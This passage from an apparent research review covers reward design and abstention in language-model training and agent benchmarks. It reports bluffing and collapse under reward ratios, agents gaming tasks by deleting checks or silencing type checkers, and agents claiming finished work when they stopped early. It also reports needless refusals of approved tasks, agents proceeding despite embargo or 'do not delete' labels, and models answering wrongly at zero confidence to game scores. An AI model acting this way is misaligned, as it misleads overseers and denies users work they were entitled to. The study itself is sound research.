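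The same comparison determines what training reinforces. Suppose a group of eight responses to a buggy program contains four bluffs and four attempts, three of which work. With r at 0.5, the group's average reward is 0.3375, and attempts average 0.0375 above it, so training reinforces them. With r at 0.36, attempts average 0.015 below the group's average. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation would favour attempts whenever r is above b, even at a ratio of 0.77, but they did not test this.

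They trained two small models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on short Python programs, half of which had a bug caused by a single change. They also used a logic task as a stand-in for code, in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The answer "derivable" stood for "correct" and earned a reward of b even without a valid proof. The answer "underivable" earned r only if the model correctly listed everything that follows from the facts and rules.

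A run counted as collapsed if the final model gave the risky verdict in at most 20% of the cases where that verdict was correct. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed on code, logic or the school maths described below. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of buggy programs that the two code models called buggy fell from about two-thirds to 0% for one model and 3% for the other.

The collapsed models still distinguished derivable from underivable goals internally, although they called almost every goal derivable. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the logic model's internal activations, and later applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions. Given one goal of each kind, the classifier ranked the two correctly 92–99% of the time.

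### Success rates that rise during training

The ratio pr/b uses the success rate from before training, and practice can raise that rate. If the rate rises enough while the model still makes attempts, attempting becomes the better choice and the model returns to it. If the model stops making attempts before then, it has none to learn from.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery. On underivable goals, the lottery paid r for the right verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both rewards paid the same on average at the start, but only the checker paid more as the model improved. The table gives the share of underivable goals that the final models called underivable, on tasks whose proofs are two or three levels deep:

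| Task | Starting ratio pr/b | With the checker | With random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.80 | 0% (two seeds) | 0% |
| Two levels | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Two levels | 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| Two levels | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Two levels | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Three levels | 0.92 | 20–47% (three runs) | 0–0.2% (three runs) |

At 0.95, the attempt rate in all four checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered. Attempts are worthwhile at this setting once they succeed more than 81% of the time, and the model's success rate rose from 77% to 86–87%. Most of the gain was real improvement, since late in training the attempts succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and only about 1 point of this came from attempting easier cases. With random rewards, the success rate stayed near its starting level while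 attempts were common.

At 0.80, an attempt would have to succeed 97% of the time to match a bluff, and no run came close to that rate. Practice can therefore rescue a run only if its ratio starts slightly below 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of whether attempts improve before they disappear. Before the three-level runs at 0.92 had finished, they recorded its forecast that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of ending above 60%. None did, and all three random-pay runs collapsed, as the simulation had predicted.

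### How correct programs pull on the verdict

The calculation so far covers only buggy programs, but half of the training programs are correct. On those, answering "correct" earns b and answering "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct". Because the model uses the same parameters for every program, some of this push carries over to the buggy ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive a stricter condition for a training step to make the model call more buggy programs buggy:

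p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate averaged over buggy programs, with more weight on those where the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ measures how strongly the correct programs influence verdicts on buggy ones. On code, it is s × W₀/W₁, where W₀ and W₁ measure how undecided the model is about correct and buggy programs, respectively. Each program adds h(1 − h) to the measure for its group, where h is the model's chance of calling it buggy. A program adds 0.25 if the model is equally likely to give either verdict, and almost nothing if it nearly always gives the same one. The value of s is 0 if training on correct programs doesn't affect verdicts on buggy ones, and 1 if it affects them as much as training on other buggy programs would.

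For the Qwen coder, W₀/W₁ was 1.04 and s was 0.89 before training, so κ was about 0.92. The condition's threshold for the ordinary ratio pr/b is about 2.1 for both code models. A threshold near 2 makes sense for a model that hardly distinguishes buggy programs from correct ones. If half of the programs are buggy, calling a random one buggy earns pr/2 on average, which is more than b only when pr/b is above 2.

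As training continues, the model learns to answer "correct" for nearly all correct programs, and those programs have less effect on further training. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before it improves. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

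Removing the correct programs from training removed the dip. When trained at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps and 100% after thirty. But the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 0%.

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe a milder form of this problem in *PreciseCoder*. They trained models to repair programs, using only buggy examples and a reward for passing tests. When they asked a 4-billion-parameter model to fix programs that were already correct, it left 19.3% of them unchanged, down from 30.6% before training. A reward that also depended on how many of the edited lines were necessary raised this share to 48.0%, still without any correct programs in training. A better-designed reward can thus make up for some of what the training data lacks.

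### Too much pay for finding bugs

If a low ratio makes the model bluff, raising r looks like the obvious remedy. It works up to a point. These are the results on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs after 100 training steps, or 200 for Phi at a ratio of 1.25:

| Ratio pr/b | Coder: buggy called buggy | Coder: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
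| (before training) | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 2, both models judged correct programs about as well as before training and found slightly more bugs. At a ratio of 3, they found many more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov attribute these false alarms to the same sharing of parameters. A higher r strengthens the push towards "buggy" on buggy programs, and some of that push carries over to correct ones. From measurements made before training, they calculated that the carried-over push would outweigh the correct programs' own pull in the other direction above a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. With one run for each model and ratio, the exact turning point is uncertain, but the drop is large and appears in both models.

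If the model thinks a program has probability q of being buggy, "buggy" earns qpr on average and "correct" earns b. Calling it buggy therefore earns more on average when q is above b/(pr), which is 50% at a ratio of 2 and 33% at a ratio of 3. Compared with the coder trained at 2, the coder trained at 3 called 19 more of every 100 buggy programs buggy, but also 34 more of every 100 correct ones, so about 36% of its extra bug reports were right. For Phi the figure was about 45%. Both figures are between 33% and 50%, so the higher reward alone can account for most of the false alarms, which needn't reflect a failure of training.

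The harm done by false alarms depends on how common bugs are. Among 1,000 programs of which 100 are buggy, the coder trained at 2 would find 74 bugs and raise 189 false alarms, while the coder trained at 3 would find 93 bugs and raise 495 false alarms. A programmer would call the second coder overcautious because it rejects so many sound programs, even though "buggy" is the risky verdict under the reward. Whether the higher reward made the coder more or less cautious therefore depends on which verdict one regards as safe.

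A penalty for wrongly accepting a program has a similar effect. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge entries to programming contests. It earned 1 point for accepting a correct program and up to about 1 point for rejecting a faulty one, most of it for a working counterexample. They also tested a version that deducted 0.5 points for accepting a faulty program. On 630 programs for hard problems, a third of them correct, the deduction reduced wrong acceptances from 46 to 31, but also reduced correct acceptances from 161 to 132.

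About two-thirds of the lost acceptances were therefore correct. Even if the model could find a counterexample for every faulty program, accepting would earn a higher expected reward whenever a program was more than 60% likely to be correct. So the penalty made this model slightly too cautious on the test programs. That caution may have suited the training set, where 85% of the programs were faulty. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of their final model.

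They also tried rewarding the verdict alone. Since most training programs were faulty, "faulty" became the safe verdict, and the model could score well by giving it without looking for bugs. It ran fewer and fewer tests, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed at 56–58%.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a model to spot false mathematical statements. Among true statements on which the model gave a verdict, the share it called false fell from about 65% to 52%. The share of all true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%, because before training the model often ran out of space without giving a verdict. This rise is also less relevant here because the reward was the same for either correct verdict, so it didn't favour calling statements false.

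### Abstaining on school maths

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested their basic condition on ordinary abstention. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the GSM8K maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of L for an error. Adding L to every reward leaves the incentives unchanged and gives the program-checking reward, with b = L for abstaining and r = 1 + L for a correct answer. The ratio pr/b equals 1 when L = p/(1 − p). Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

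| Penalty L | Share of critical penalty | Answering threshold | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model went from answering nearly everything to answering nearly nothing, as an agent would if it couldn't tell easy problems from hard ones. The run with a penalty of 2.9 kept answering because its accuracy rose above the 75% threshold within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.4, accuracy on the problems the model answered reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering.

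At that highest penalty, the model abstained on every test problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Eight successes don't prove a success rate above 90%, but the model probably exceeded that rate on many of these problems, so abstaining on all of them was excess caution. This result fits the gradient explanation of silence, in which losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. Unlike Che and colleagues, Bottman and Oblomkov didn't force the trained model to answer, so they couldn't confirm that it could still solve the problems.

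At lower penalties, the model abstained too rarely on hard problems. With a penalty of 2.9, it abstained on only 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle run, abstention on easy puzzles surged and then fell back. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that rising success rates could also explain this pattern. In Che and colleagues' theory, it occurs because the model slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones. A lottery could help to decide between these explanations if it rewarded answers at random, with the chance of reward on each puzzle set to the model's starting success rate on that puzzle. If abstention still fell back, rewarding better answers couldn't be the cause, so the result would favour Che and colleagues' theory.

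### Paying generously, then cutting

Training raises the success rate, so a model may later cope with a ratio r/b that would have made it collapse at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training first at a higher r/b, with a real checker, and then measuring the success rate again. Once the new rate times the intended r/b is above 1, the developer can switch to the intended values of r and b. KARL also begins with a lenient stage, but it switches at the halfway point instead of waiting for the success rate to meet a measured condition.

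On the two-level logic task, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 77% to 87%. They then cut r to the value that had given a ratio of 0.95 at the start. Because the success rate had risen, the same r now gave a ratio of 1.06. At every check over the next 100 steps, the model called 89–99% of underivable goals underivable, whereas the models trained at the lower r from the start had first fallen to 6–48%.

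To see how much the checker contributed, they repeated the generous phase with random rewards. The success rate stayed at 76%, so the ratio after the cut was only 0.93. They then trained this model with the checker, and it dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. The generous phase seems to have helped even without raising the success rate, probably because the model's verdicts on derivable goals had already stabilized.

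The schedule made a larger difference on the three-level task. The generous phase there lasted 200 steps, rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs or lists, and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the reward cut, three runs stayed at 67% or above and ended at 78–82%. Without the generous phase, three runs with the same reduced rewards fell to lows of 4–15% before ending at 20–47%. However, the runs on the schedule had 200 more training steps in total, and all three started from the same generously trained model.

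Nobody has yet tried the schedule on code, where it would be harder to use because bug reports increase from the start at a ratio of about 2.1, and false alarms begin to spread at almost the same ratio. Starting at a ratio of 3, as on the two-level task, would teach the model to reject sound programs, and lowering the ratio later might not undo this.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that changes continuously. In their maze task, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, c points for retreating to an easily reached safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. When c was 0.1, the agent stopped retreating, and at every tested value of 0.3 or more, it soon did nothing but retreat. They then set c to a fixed fraction of the agent's current success rate, so that retreating earned little until the agent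 had learned to reach the goal. This rule allowed useful learning in the maze, but in maths training it could make a language model stop abstaining.

They had more success with a different training objective, which maximizes a weighted sum of the logarithm of the chance of success and the logarithm of the chance of avoiding an error. Because the logarithm falls steeply as a chance approaches zero, the incentive to succeed stays strong even when successes are rare. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way with prompts asking for different degrees of caution. On problems from AIME, a US maths competition, the model gave wrong answers to 79.1% when told to attempt everything and 8.9% under the most cautious prompt, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

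## Tool-using agents that stop, ask or avoid the task

An agent that books flights or edits code can leave a task undone in more ways than an agent that only answers questions. It can refuse, ask the user a question, stop partway, or do something easier and present it as the task. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that stop early on large or difficult tasks and claim to have finished. The online post *why do models task game* uses the term "task gaming" for actions that only appear to complete a task, such as writing a program designed only to pass the given tests.

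Asking differs from giving up because the agent can finish the task once the user replies. Suppose a correct action scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and a question always leads to the correct action but uses some of the user's time, which is worth c points. Asking then scores 1 − c, so guessing scores higher on average only when the chance of being right is above 1 − c/(1 + L). If c is 0.1, that threshold is 95% when L is 1 and 99% when L is 9. If the agent could only give up and score nothing, the thresholds would be 50% and 90%. An agent that can ask should therefore guess much less often, provided that someone is there to answer.

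### When stopping comes too late

Many of the actions an agent takes can't be undone, whereas a chatbot can correct a wrong answer in its next message. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight first and then found no suitable seat, which left the user with no reservation. Checking for seats first would have avoided this. Abstaining halfway through a task can be worse than refusing at the start.

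Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that guesses also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes five independent guesses that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. Agents usually leave no record of such guesses, so the user has no chance to object.

Liu and colleagues therefore count an agent as abstaining only if it ends by refusing or asking, without having taken the action in question. They mention a similar benchmark by Luo, Wen and Wang, *Agentic Abstention*, which also measures how quickly agents stop on shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks that have become impossible.

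### Eight reasons not to act

The AgentAbstain benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. Agents can detect the first five kinds of problem in the table before they start work, and the last three only by using their tools. Each score is the share of pairs in which the agent handled both tasks correctly, averaged over 17 models.

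| Problem | Example | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record" without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| Contradictory request | Book the same cabin class and also a different one | 33% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary to a company channel | 36% |
| Missing tool | Send a Slack message with only email tools | 67% |
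| Failed tool | An essential step always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Newly discovered risk | Files to delete carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |

Agents did best when they lacked a tool, probably because a missing tool makes a task hard to continue. An agent can, however, overlook a conflict between two sources and continue the task.

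The agents were no more careful on tasks where an action would change something. They correctly abstained on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. Language models respond similarly weakly to penalties stated in a prompt. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a user's account, and failed only because the account held $4,825.

On tasks where the problem appeared during the work, agents failed to abstain properly 37% of the time. In about three-quarters of those failures, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the relevant information. GPT-5.4, for example, identified a file as confidential and under embargo, then analysed it for the user anyway.

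### Why each task needs a counterpart

An agent that refuses everything would score 100% on a test made up only of tasks it should decline. If each of those tasks is paired with one the agent should carry out, and a pair counts only when the agent gets both right, an agent that always refuses scores zero, and so does one that always acts. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both tasks right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

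These are the results for ten of the 17 models. The last column gives the share of sound tasks on which the agent abstained. Liu and colleagues report that share for three models, and for the others it follows from their statistics on how well each model distinguished the two kinds of task.

| Model | Sound tasks: acted correctly | Flawed tasks: abstained correctly | Both correct | Sound tasks: abstained |
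|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 65.2% | 59.4% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 66.3% | 53.0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3% | 61.2% | 52.6% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.3% | 70.1% | 49.5% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 82.2% | 62.1% | 48.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.2% | 52.1% | 33.5% | 12% |
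| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 44.8% | 33.3% | 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same on pairs, but Opus abstained far more often. Most of Opus's failures on sound tasks were needless abstentions. Kimi K2.5 failed even more sound tasks than Opus, but only about a third of those failures were abstentions, so a low completion rate alone doesn't show that an agent is too cautious.

The choice between the two leading models depends on how many requests are flawed. Half of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, but suppose only 5% of everyday requests are. Out of 1,000 requests, Opus would complete 136 fewer sound tasks than Gemini and mishandle 7 fewer flawed ones. Its caution would be worthwhile only if mishandling a flawed request did about 20 times as much harm as completing a sound one did good. The harm could easily be that great for a $5 million transfer, but not for a badly sorted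 inbox. However, the comparison understates Opus's usefulness, because the benchmark counts a question to the user as a failure on a sound task, even if a short reply would have let the agent finish.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding instructions to be careful. The mild version told agents they could ask or decline if something was unclear. The strong version listed checks to make before acting and required agents to stop if any check failed.

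| Model and instruction | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both correct | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
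| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The strong instruction greatly improved Gemini 3 Flash, which had been acting too readily, but it made Opus abstain on 41% of sound tasks. A test with only flawed tasks would have shown both models improving and not detected the harm to Opus.

Differences of a few points between models mean little, since each model ran most tasks only once and the margin of error for comparing two models is about ±5.5 points. A language model wrote the tasks, but human reviewers judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed.

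### Scores that count only finished tasks

Most agent benchmarks report the share of tasks completed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that this pushes agents to proceed when they should pause, a tendency they call compliance bias. In one of their tests, the request is "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", and the company has two employees named Sarah. Under completion scoring, an agent that picks one at random has a 50% chance of earning the point and loses no points for paying the wrong person. If it asks which Sarah the user means, it uses up a turn and may earn nothing. This scoring makes the answering threshold effectively zero, as ordinary right-or-wrong grading does.

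They see the same incentive in training, where human raters tend to prefer confident responses, and in products, where companies track completion rates. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) adds that some training environments may have no simulated user, so reporting a problem would never earn a reward. Developers can include impossible tasks that reward giving up. But if the flaw in those tasks is always quick to find, an agent may learn to admit defeat early on but never after long work. The essay presents this as a guess and has no direct evidence of what companies' training environments contain.

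Some of the AgentAbstain results fit the argument. On average, the 17 models handled 81% of sound tasks correctly but only 59% of flawed ones. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, success on sound tasks rose from 82.2% to 86.9%, while success on flawed tasks fell from 52.5% to 43.0%. V4 Pro distinguished the two kinds about as well as V3.2 but acted more often, as training that rewards action would lead it to do.

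In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that programmers had already fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes to the code in 35–65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 60.5% of cases, but only 47.5% when instructed to reproduce the bug first. The figure rose to 88.5% when it was also told that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix.

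### Agents that stop when they should proceed

Completion scores can't explain every failure, because some agents also stop needlessly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous requests, which lacked a necessary detail, check or approval, and 24 requests that the user had explicitly approved. They compared a plain prompt, a cautious prompt, and a version that added software checks outside the model. The table gives results for four of the models.

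| Model | Plain: hazards stopped | Plain: approved tasks done | Cautious: hazards stopped | Cautious: approved tasks done | With checks: hazards stopped | With checks: approved tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 91.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 4.2% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 29.2% | 75.8% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% |
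| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 7 of the 24 approved tasks, even though the plain prompt told it to work efficiently and not delay. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this another form of compliance bias, but an incentive to finish tasks can't make an agent decline them. Safety training is a more plausible cause, but they did not test it.

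The cautious prompt only asked models to avoid guessing and to check that users wanted sensitive operations. Yet GPT-4o went from completing 19 of the 24 approved tasks to one, because it kept asking for confirmation that users had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks under the same prompt. These results are rough, since the 24 tasks appear to be variations on only four originals.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian credit the external checks with restoring completion rates. However, those checks can only block actions, so they can't make an agent act more often. The accompanying prompt also told models not to ask again once a user had confirmed, and that instruction probably accounts for most of the recovery.

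Needless stopping also appeared when Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents bugs that an earlier, faulty patch had failed to fix. Permission to abstain raised the share of these bugs that GPT-5.4 mini left alone from 77.3% to 93.6% and lowered the share it repaired from 5.3% to 2.9%. About 15% of the extra abstentions therefore prevented a repair that would have worked. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was about 25%. Most of the extra abstentions avoided a failed repair, although they could also leave a user believing that the bug was gone. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, permission to abstain did not reduce either model's success rate.

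A benchmark that gave credit for every pause would encourage agents to pause needlessly, much as rewards for refusing taught search agents to refuse instead of searching. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a benchmark on which an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, higher than GPT-4o. They recommend giving credit for warranted pauses and pairing each hazardous request with an approved version, so that needless pauses lower an agent's score.

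### Giving up on a long repair

An agent may also avoid a task because it looks like too much work. An experiment posted on an online forum used a coding task from *why do models task game*. The model had to add a file to a Python package and set up an automatic check that blocks any commit (saved change) while the code contains type errors, such as text where a function expects a number. The package already had type errors, and the prompt included an instruction to fix any that came up.

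The experimenters ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that doesn't write out its reasoning, 100 times with each of three error counts:

| Existing errors | Runs that quit without committing | Of those, runs with no repairs at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 |

When there were 258 errors, the model typically quit after 17 of its 100 available steps. In one run, the check blocked the commit, and the model swapped the difficult task for an easy one by presenting the block as proof that the check worked.

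The experimenters then added a statement about grading to the 258-error task. Without one, 2 runs in 100 had begun a repair that the type checker confirmed. When the experimenters stated that only a clean commit would earn credit, 1 run in 100 did. When they promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed, 41 did, so the promise of partial credit caused the increase.

This looks like strategic abstention. If the model has almost no chance of fixing all 258 errors, trying earns almost no expected reward under all-or-nothing grading, whereas partial credit rewards each repair. Quitting was therefore not excess caution under the stated rule, though a user would probably have preferred some progress to none.

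The promise may also have worked by clarifying the task. In some runs without it, the model wrote that the existing errors weren't part of the job. Grading by the number of errors fixed makes clear that they are. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that repairing the errors is the main task while keeping the all-or-nothing rule. If the model then began repairs in many more runs, clarifying the task would explain at least part of the promise's effect.

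No run finished the repair. With partial credit, 18 runs hit the step limit while still working, compared with 2 in the original version, so the count of 41 may understate how many made a serious attempt. In both graded versions, 12 runs forced a commit through with a workaround, such as deleting the check or silencing the type checker. Partial credit produced more work without visibly changing the amount of cheating, but the experimenters estimate that 100 runs per version could reliably detect only changes of about 19 percentage points or more.

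### What partial credit may reward instead

The experimenters only promised the model partial credit and did not train it on that reward. In GRPO training, partial credit would also let a model learn from a group of runs that all failed, because a run that fixed 100 errors would get a higher reward than one that fixed none.

Partial credit can also reward work that is of little use. Suppose 200 of the 258 errors are easy to fix and 58 are hard. An agent that fixes the easy ones and quits earns 78% of the credit, but the check still blocks the commit. An agent could also earn full credit by silencing the type checker, unless the grader checks for that.

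One run in the experiment may have earned a near-perfect score by breaking a file. It scored 0.996 because the type checker found only one remaining error, a line with faulty indentation. Type checkers usually stop at such an error without checking the rest of the code, and the model wrote in its closing message that errors remained throughout the code.

*why do models task game* reports that partial credit also influenced whether DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed a task, so the finding that the number of workarounds did not change in Qwen may not hold for other models.

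A developer could give credit only if the program still runs and the checker's settings are unchanged, and could reserve part of the reward for a clean commit. With half reserved, the agent in the example would earn 39% of the reward for the easy repairs instead of 78%, and would have more reason to attempt the hard ones. But halving the reward for each repair would also weaken the agent's incentive to start when finishing seems impossible.

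## Requiring an answer and a stated confidence

Most of the remedies so far change the reward an agent gets for declining. Che and colleagues instead remove the option of declining during training. The model must answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be right. The user then picks a threshold and discards any answer whose reported confidence is below it.

One trained model can then serve people with different stakes. In the earlier example of 100 questions, if the agent accurately reports its chance of being right, someone who needs 50% certainty accepts 70 answers and someone who needs 75% accepts 40. Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, trained a separate model for each penalty. Using one model depends on its reported confidence being accurate, so training has to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

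### How the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. Its average score is

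p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

Changing c affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p, so the best policy is to state the true chance. With p at 0.6, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.24, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 90% gives 0.33. A rule that used the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because stating 100% would then score 0.40 on average, compared with 0.48 for stating 60%. Statisticians call a rule proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

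The Brier score squares the error, so it penalizes small misstatements lightly. A model that states 60% when its true chance of being correct is 85% worsens its average score by 0.0625.

### Why the Brier score needs a bonus for correct answers

For training, Che and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. A model that knows its chance p and reports it honestly then earns 1 − p + p² on average. The table shows this score alone and with a bonus for each correct answer:

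| Chance of being right | Brier term alone | With 1 point for a correct answer | With 2 points for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With the Brier term alone, a model that is right 30% of the time can raise its score from 0.79 to 0.91 by dropping to 10%, provided it lowers its stated confidence to match. This happens because the term rewards predictability, and an answer that is sure to be wrong is fully predictable. The incentive to get worse applies to every question the model gets right less than half the time. Adding 2 points for a correct answer reverses the incentive, since the model then earns 1.39 at 30% accuracy and 1.11 at 10%.

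A bonus of 1 point also makes better answers score higher, but Che and colleagues show that the bonus must exceed 1 to give a model that answers wrongly at zero confidence a reason to improve. With a 1-point bonus, a correct answer stated at zero confidence earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as a wrong answer stated at zero confidence. The model therefore gains nothing by finding the right answer unless it also raises its confidence.

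Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* when they trained models to answer questions about future events, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Their "Brier score" already includes one point for a correct answer, so it differs from the 1-point column only by a constant. A model trained on this score answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a further reward for accuracy, which raises the bonus for a correct answer above 1, cut that to about 4%.

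Abstention had thus returned even though the design required an answer. With a 1-point bonus, an attempt with a 5% chance of success, honestly marked 5%, earns only 0.0025 more on average than "Unknown" at zero confidence. With a 2-point bonus, it earns 0.0525 more. Answering "Unknown" didn't protect users from errors, because they could have discarded a guess marked 5%.

The choice of proper scoring rule also affects whether a model makes an honest attempt. The log score penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty has no upper limit. With one point for a correct answer, an honest attempt scores better on average than a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence only if its chance of success is above about 65%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that no finite bonus for correct answers removes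 this incentive to answer wrongly for every question. When they tried the log score, the model learned to give deliberately invalid answers at zero confidence.

### Training on correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues' main method gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs containing the facts needed for each answer. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned about each question, answered it, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence.

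The table compares this training with training that rewards only correctness. One row adds a second model, trained afterwards to judge the first model's answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers that have similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
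|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, about what it would have if it claimed near-certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

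This reward has the same 1-point bonus that led Chandak and colleagues' model to answer "Unknown", but accuracy barely fell here. This is probably because the model could answer many of the HotpotQA questions, so its confidence was rarely near zero, where the incentive to improve disappears.

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will be useful. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence for every answer would have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help a user choose which answers to discard. For that, right answers need to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the model trained with the Brier term gave the right one higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a modest ability, and any strict threshold would discard many correct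 answers.

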